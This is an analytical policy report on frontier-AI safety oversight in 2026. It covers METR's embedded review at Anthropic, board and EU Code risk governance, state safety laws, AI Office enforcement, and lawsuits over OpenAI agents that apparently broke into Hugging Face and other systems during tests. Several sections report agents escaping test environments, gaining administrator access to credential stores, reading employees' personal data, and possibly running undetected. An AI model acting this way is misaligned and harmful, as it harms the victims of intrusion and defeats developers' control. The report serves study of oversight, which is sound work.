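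METR (2026) had already reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was low. It had published both the original review and an updated one. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge.

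In an earlier review, METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith. Giving reviewers access like an employee's should reduce the need for such assumptions. If Anthropic says it monitors every agent, an outside reviewer can only ask for evidence, but a reviewer with employee-like access may be able to search the company's records for unmonitored agents.

A week after the announcement, the law professor Evelyn Aswad questioned in the legal publication Just Security whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. According to the publication's summary of her article, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), a viable and transparent evaluation system needs more than this approach.

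*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers one way to judge METR's independence. Under its conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payments that depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. Anthropic's lack of a veto fits these conditions, but a redaction could conflict with full editorial control if it removed a finding rather than a trade secret.

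The conditions also come from an interested party, because METR belongs to the forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's members depend on a small group of donors and exchange staff with the industry and each other. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. This link suggests the field is small, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic influences METR's conclusions.

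In the sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a stronger argument, pointing out that the forum's detailed rules overlook pending job offers and can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in March and its access is up for renewal in June. The company doesn't have to pay for a favorable report or threaten anyone, because the evaluator already knows it can't do its work without access.

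METR has published uncomfortable findings about four leading developers, which is some evidence against this worry. But those findings covered the companies as a group, and an evaluator takes a bigger risk when it criticizes the one company that hosts it. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing access for several years, and METR could bar its six staff members from taking jobs at Anthropic for some time afterwards.

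Even independent evaluations need companies to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Anthropic's directors and trustees could address the last problem by requiring management to respond to each finding before a major release.

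### Who owns the safety plan at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other developers have published less about who makes safety decisions. In the safety frameworks they issued in 2025, these decisions lay mostly with managers:

- **Google:** Plans for dealing with a model that reaches a warning level go to internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. The framework names two other possible councils but leaves open which of them must approve a plan.
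- **Meta:** A leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests, or require more safeguards. The framework doesn't name the team's members.
- **Microsoft:** The executives in charge of AI governance, or people they delegate, decide whether to deploy a model. The framework also refers to internal audit and oversight by the board.
- **xAI:** The company planned to make particular people, called risk owners, responsible for particular risks, without naming them in the framework.

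An outsider could identify the relevant body most easily at Google, but even there it's hard to tell who makes the final decision, as GovAI's reviewer also found.

The board committees that the Joint Commitment requires should make the directors' role clearer at Google, Meta and xAI, but not at Microsoft, which did not sign. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect the directors who would sit on the committee. Its members could therefore be independent of management in the usual legal sense and still owe their seats to the chief executive whose decisions they review.

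### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The EU Code has the most detailed rules on this subject. Its Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- **Oversight:** A board committee or another suitable independent body supervises how the company handles risk.
- **Ownership:** The executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks their work.
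- **Assurance:** An internal auditor, with outside help where appropriate, tells the overseers whether the safety measures are adequate.

The AI Office will presume that a company complies if it follows this pattern and the executive who monitors risk does not also run the activities that create it. Otherwise, a head of research who had promised a model by a set date might also have to tell the board that it wasn't safe.

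Companies must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility. The rest of Commitment 8 requires them to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Even a monitoring team of 20 people might be unable to do its job if the training team had reserved all the computing power.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, focuses on the four-part division of responsibilities because companies most need clarification on it. It interprets the rules using the Code's ordinary wording, its purpose and related law, and notes how they reflect practice in other safety-critical industries. It also sets priorities for companies and gives them a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities.

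Anthropic and Google have both signed the EU Code. Their public arrangements fit the pattern only in part:

| Responsibility | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board with a Trust-elected majority when every seat is full | Internal councils |
| Ownership | Executives who run research and products | Executives who run research and products |
| Support and monitoring | Responsible scaling officer | AGI Safety Council |
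| Assurance | METR, among others | Outsiders "as needed" |

Anthropic's weak point is monitoring. In 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the responsible scaling officer, who looks after the safety framework. If Kaplan still holds both jobs, and his job as chief science officer includes running the research that creates the risks, Anthropic doesn't meet the condition for the presumption. The Trust can't make up for this, because its trustees don't supervise daily work.

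Google has more of a problem with oversight. The Code allows a council to oversee risk only if it is suitably independent, and Google's council of managers is a doubtful substitute for a board committee. Google's assurance also looks weaker than Anthropic's, because Google's framework lets the company decide when it needs outsiders.

Neither gap proves a breach. Companies may divide the responsibilities differently if that suits their structure, and the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks, which could describe bodies that companies have not disclosed publicly. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation because it compares companies' public documents with the Code's third draft.

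### Fast, well-informed and dependent

A board can stop a launch the day it learns of a problem, while a regulator may first have to request documents and give the company time to reply. Directors can also see test results that would be dangerous to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims, so for now an internal body may be the only one with enough evidence to act. OpenAI's committee twice asked for a model to be delayed, according to its chair.

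Anthropic's record on speed is less encouraging. Its trust can elect directors at any time, but it left a seat empty for about five months in a year when AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. The trustees may have been looking for a director without conflicts of interest, which would be a good reason to take time.

Dependence on the company is the more serious weakness, because it can also undermine the advantage in evidence. Directors and trustees get most of their information from managers. If staff notice a dangerous behavior on Friday and managers don't mention it until after Monday's launch, the board can't stop the launch, even though it has the power to act immediately. Directors and trustees also owe their positions partly to the company, since Meta's founder votes on its directors and Anthropic is consulted about new trustees.

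At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, letting outside assessors report directly to the overseers would help more than adding another committee. Anthropic already has six METR staff members inside the company, and its trustees can remove most of its directors, so it could let METR report serious findings directly to the Trust.

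## How regulators, legislators and courts respond

Public authorities can demand information under threat of a penalty, while boards and trustees depend on managers for it. Authorities can also make a company's voluntary promises binding. Legislators can require companies to publish a safety plan and follow it. A regulator enforcing a broader law can use a voluntary code to assess compliance, and a court can treat a broken promise as deceptive or negligent. Authorities tried all of these approaches in 2026, but by early December none had announced a fine or won a final judgment against a frontier developer over its safety practices.

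### State laws that bind companies to their own plans

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but it doesn't set a level of safety that models must reach. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

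Companies may still rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Zhu found that companies often failed to announce such changes clearly, so this requirement could matter a good deal. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must regularly send summaries to the state on the risks from models they use only internally, but the public may never hear about those risks.

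New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, it applies to developers above the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. California and New York rely more on companies' own reports.

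The deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident also differ. A company must tell New York within 72 hours of discovering one, but has 15 days to tell California. The company will probably write one report and send it to both states, so in practice California may also receive it within 72 hours.

The reporting deadline applies only if the event counts as an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries when they broke into Hugging Face, so whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion depended on a judgment about catastrophic risk, which OpenAI would have been the first to make.

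Negotiation can weaken binding laws as well as voluntary codes. The New York legislature originally approved maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill in December 2025. California's fines can reach $1 million per violation.

These are small sums for the companies. If postponing a launch by a month would cost a developer $300 million in sales, a single $1 million fine gives it little reason to wait for a test its framework requires. The publicity might hurt more than the fine, and a company that breaks several promises can face several penalties.

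Laws of this kind also penalize precise promises more than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test every new model, while another says that it may consider outside testing. Both then release a model that no outsider has tested. Only the first has broken the law, although both did the same thing. The EU Code avoids some of this problem because its text is the same for every signatory.

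### The complaint about an OpenAI coding model

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability, and the group alleged that the company had skipped safeguards its own framework required for such models. OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous and thought the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

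According to Fortune (2026), the group replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He summarized its requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and follow it.

The dispute raises the question of who decides what an unclear framework means, which SB 53 leaves to the courts. If the developer's own interpretation prevails, the developer can escape most complaints by finding an ambiguity afterwards. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, vague wording would become a risk for developers, giving them a reason to write more clearly.

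The complaint has led to no known case, so no court has had to choose. The California attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". The attorney general sued OpenAI nine months later over a different event, and press accounts of that lawsuit mention older consumer and nuisance laws but not SB 53.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Gao Ya (2026) traces these powers to Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act and reports that the office can also order a company to withdraw a model. For a company with annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for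 one violation.

Refusing a request for information is itself an offense, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the likely sequence, in which the Commission asks once, asks again if it gets no answer, and can then fine the company for failing to reply. The company could be fined even if its model were safe.

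The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research assigned six to its pilot at OpenAI. At that rate, the whole unit could examine six companies at once, with nobody left to read reports or assess the models of smaller developers. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, and it has new channels for public complaints, whistleblowers, and businesses that build on other companies' models.

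According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively and complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from "a corporate blog post". Euractiv had earlier reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both accounts can be true if the notice arrived at about the same time as the public announcement, or if the AI Office received it without telling Parliament. OpenAI learned of the attack days late, so even a prompt notice would have come after the damage.

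### Requests for information and the dispute over testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers either to have signed the EU Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The Office therefore uses the Code to assess even companies that refused to sign it.

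Suppose two developers, only one of which has signed the Code, each report a serious cybersecurity breach nine days after discovering it. The Code sets a deadline of five days, while the Act requires a report "without undue delay". The signatory has missed a deadline it accepted. The regulator already considers five days reasonable, so the other developer must persuade it that nine was not too slow. The Code therefore matters to both companies mainly as evidence of what the Act requires.

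The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August requests covered cybersecurity, outside evaluators' access to models, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

Virkkunen added that the Commission sent some providers no request because it was already in close contact with them. She did not name them, but they may include signatories, which have regular contact with the Commission through their taskforce. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, did receive requests, over agents that had entered outside systems.

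According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarizing that report, the office wrote to the companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's description of these requests closely matches what she said in August, so some may be the same letters.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not police the testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

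Under the official's interpretation, whether the Act applies would depend heavily on where the victim and its customers are. If an agent escaped from a test in California and damaged only a server in Ohio with no European customers, the Act would not apply. If the same mistake by the developer let the agent damage a company that also served customers in Berlin, the Act might apply.

The Code's signatories promise to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's development, but the Commission can't fine them for breaking the Code alone. If Scannell is right, a signatory could neglect its promises during testing without risking a fine, provided the model met the Act's requirements by the time it went on sale.

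The AI Office had announced no fines or corrective orders by early December. After four months, that isn't strong evidence of weakness, because the office has to establish the facts before it can penalize anyone. But the question about testing will limit what it can do about the incidents that have worried people most.

### California's deception case against OpenAI

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that mislead consumers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the Joint Commitment, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord contains no penalty, but if a signatory ignores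 it, the FTC could treat the company's public promise as a deceptive claim.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on a similar theory. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which is interference with a right the whole community shares.

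California's central allegation of deception is that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents of losing control of agents during testing, though it told investigators there had been more than 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI may argue that many of the other incidents were too minor to publish. The state would then have to show that the omissions misled people about how safe the tests were.

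*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives more detail from the complaint. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses. The state complains that OpenAI answered its September subpoena mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents.

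Bonta wants a court order to end the alleged practices and the danger, the surrender of profits made from them, and repayment of money wrongly obtained. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the company and its nonprofit. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents, the penalties would be at least $265,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. If the court counted a million people, the penalties could reach $5 billion.

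OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major developer faces. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. OpenAI's objection about fairness is reasonable, but it doesn't address the allegation that the company misled people about its own tests.

Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The state accused the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" and hiding serious risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and negligence, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported. It also names Sam Altman personally.

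The two main charges require different evidence. To prove deception, a state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, while negligence requires proof that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed someone. A published framework could help prove either charge, because it may contain the misleading statement and can show what precautions the company considered reasonable.

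In September, Florida also requested an order that would let OpenAI develop new models only under outside supervision. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause shows that a company may change its behavior before a judge rules, although OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that month. Eight more states sued in October over ChatGPT's alleged encouragement of self-harm and violence. They also want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

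### A hacking claim and a suit to stop frontier development

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), brought a private suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, in a complaint dated 29 September. Neither Hugging Face nor its users brought the suit. LASST doesn't need to prove that OpenAI broke a promise, because it relies on California's law against unauthorized access to computers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that this law covers anyone who knowingly accesses a system without permission or causes someone or something else to do so.

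OpenAI might object that its agents chose the target themselves. In response, LASST cites a California law, in effect since January, that bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But the hacking law requires knowledge, so OpenAI can still argue that it did not know what its agents were doing until days later. LASST could reply that OpenAI's staff noticed warnings in May and June.

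LASST is seeking a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits went much further on 12 November, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in the same San Francisco court and asked a judge to bar the companies from developing more advanced models. Like Bonta, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Their complaint lists five practices they consider unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

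Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such statements show that executives knew of a danger, which matters in a nuisance case. But suits like this also give executives a reason to say less about risk, which would leave employees and the public less informed. California's case gives companies a reason to say more, because it seeks to penalize a company for telling people too little.

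The nonprofits must first show that they have a right to sue. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their argument that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms AI threatens. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on a similar basis, so theirs may well succeed. The remedy is harder to get because a judge would have to decide which models are too advanced to develop, a question legislators have mostly avoided. A judge would probably find it easier to order a narrower measure, such as better isolation of tests. When Bot Mutiny reviewed the case on 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

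Another lawsuit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to a CBS News report that Bot Mutiny cites. The same companies are also being sued for refusing to stop. Whatever its merits, the suit over the alleged agreement could make developers more nervous about coordinating on safety, which the Joint Commitment requires them to do. A law ordering them all to slow down would not have this problem.

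### Do weak codes bring stronger laws or delay them?

Some people hope that a weak voluntary code will embarrass legislators into passing a stronger law. Others fear that it will give them an excuse to wait. The order of events gives some support to both:

| Date | Measure | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | No |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Yes |
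| July 2025 | EU Code | No |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Yes |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Yes |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Yes |
| August 2026 | AI Office gains its power to fine | Yes |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment | No |

California is the best case for the hopeful view, because companies' voluntary practice gave legislators both a model for a law and a reason to make the practice compulsory. SB 53 became law 16 months after companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks, and it requires much the same thing. Legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or sufficiently.

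SB 53 is stronger than the Seoul text mainly because the state can enforce it. Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 makes a company keep such a promise only if it appears in the company's own framework, and several companies have since weakened theirs. The voluntary code may therefore have limited what the law requires, as well as prompting the law.

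The strongest evidence that voluntary codes delay legislation comes from Congress. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation arrived, and more than three years later there is still no comparable federal law. But California legislators acted even though the commitments covered the same companies there, so the codes alone can't explain the difference. Presidential opposition and industry's campaign spending against state rules are at least as plausible as explanations.

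An earlier California bill, SB 1047, is also poor evidence that voluntary commitments delay legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, but he did not argue that the companies' promises were enough. His main stated objection was that the bill focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them.

The EU fits neither account, because legislators had already passed the AI Act when drafting of the Code began, and the Act set the date on which the AI Office could start imposing fines. The Code could affect what the Act means in practice, but it didn't cause the law or delay its enforcement.

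Proposed laws can also influence voluntary codes. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment five days later. They can't have drafted it in response to the bill alone, but they signed when the threat of binding rules was growing, as we would expect if companies adopt voluntary codes to avoid legislation. The threat has grown further because Democrats, who want more regulation, won control of Congress in November.

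Signatories to the Joint Commitment agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, before Illinois begins requiring annual audits in 2028. If the first voluntary audits are thorough, they will give Illinois a tested method to enforce, but companies may present even superficial audits as established practice when officials decide what a proper audit must include.
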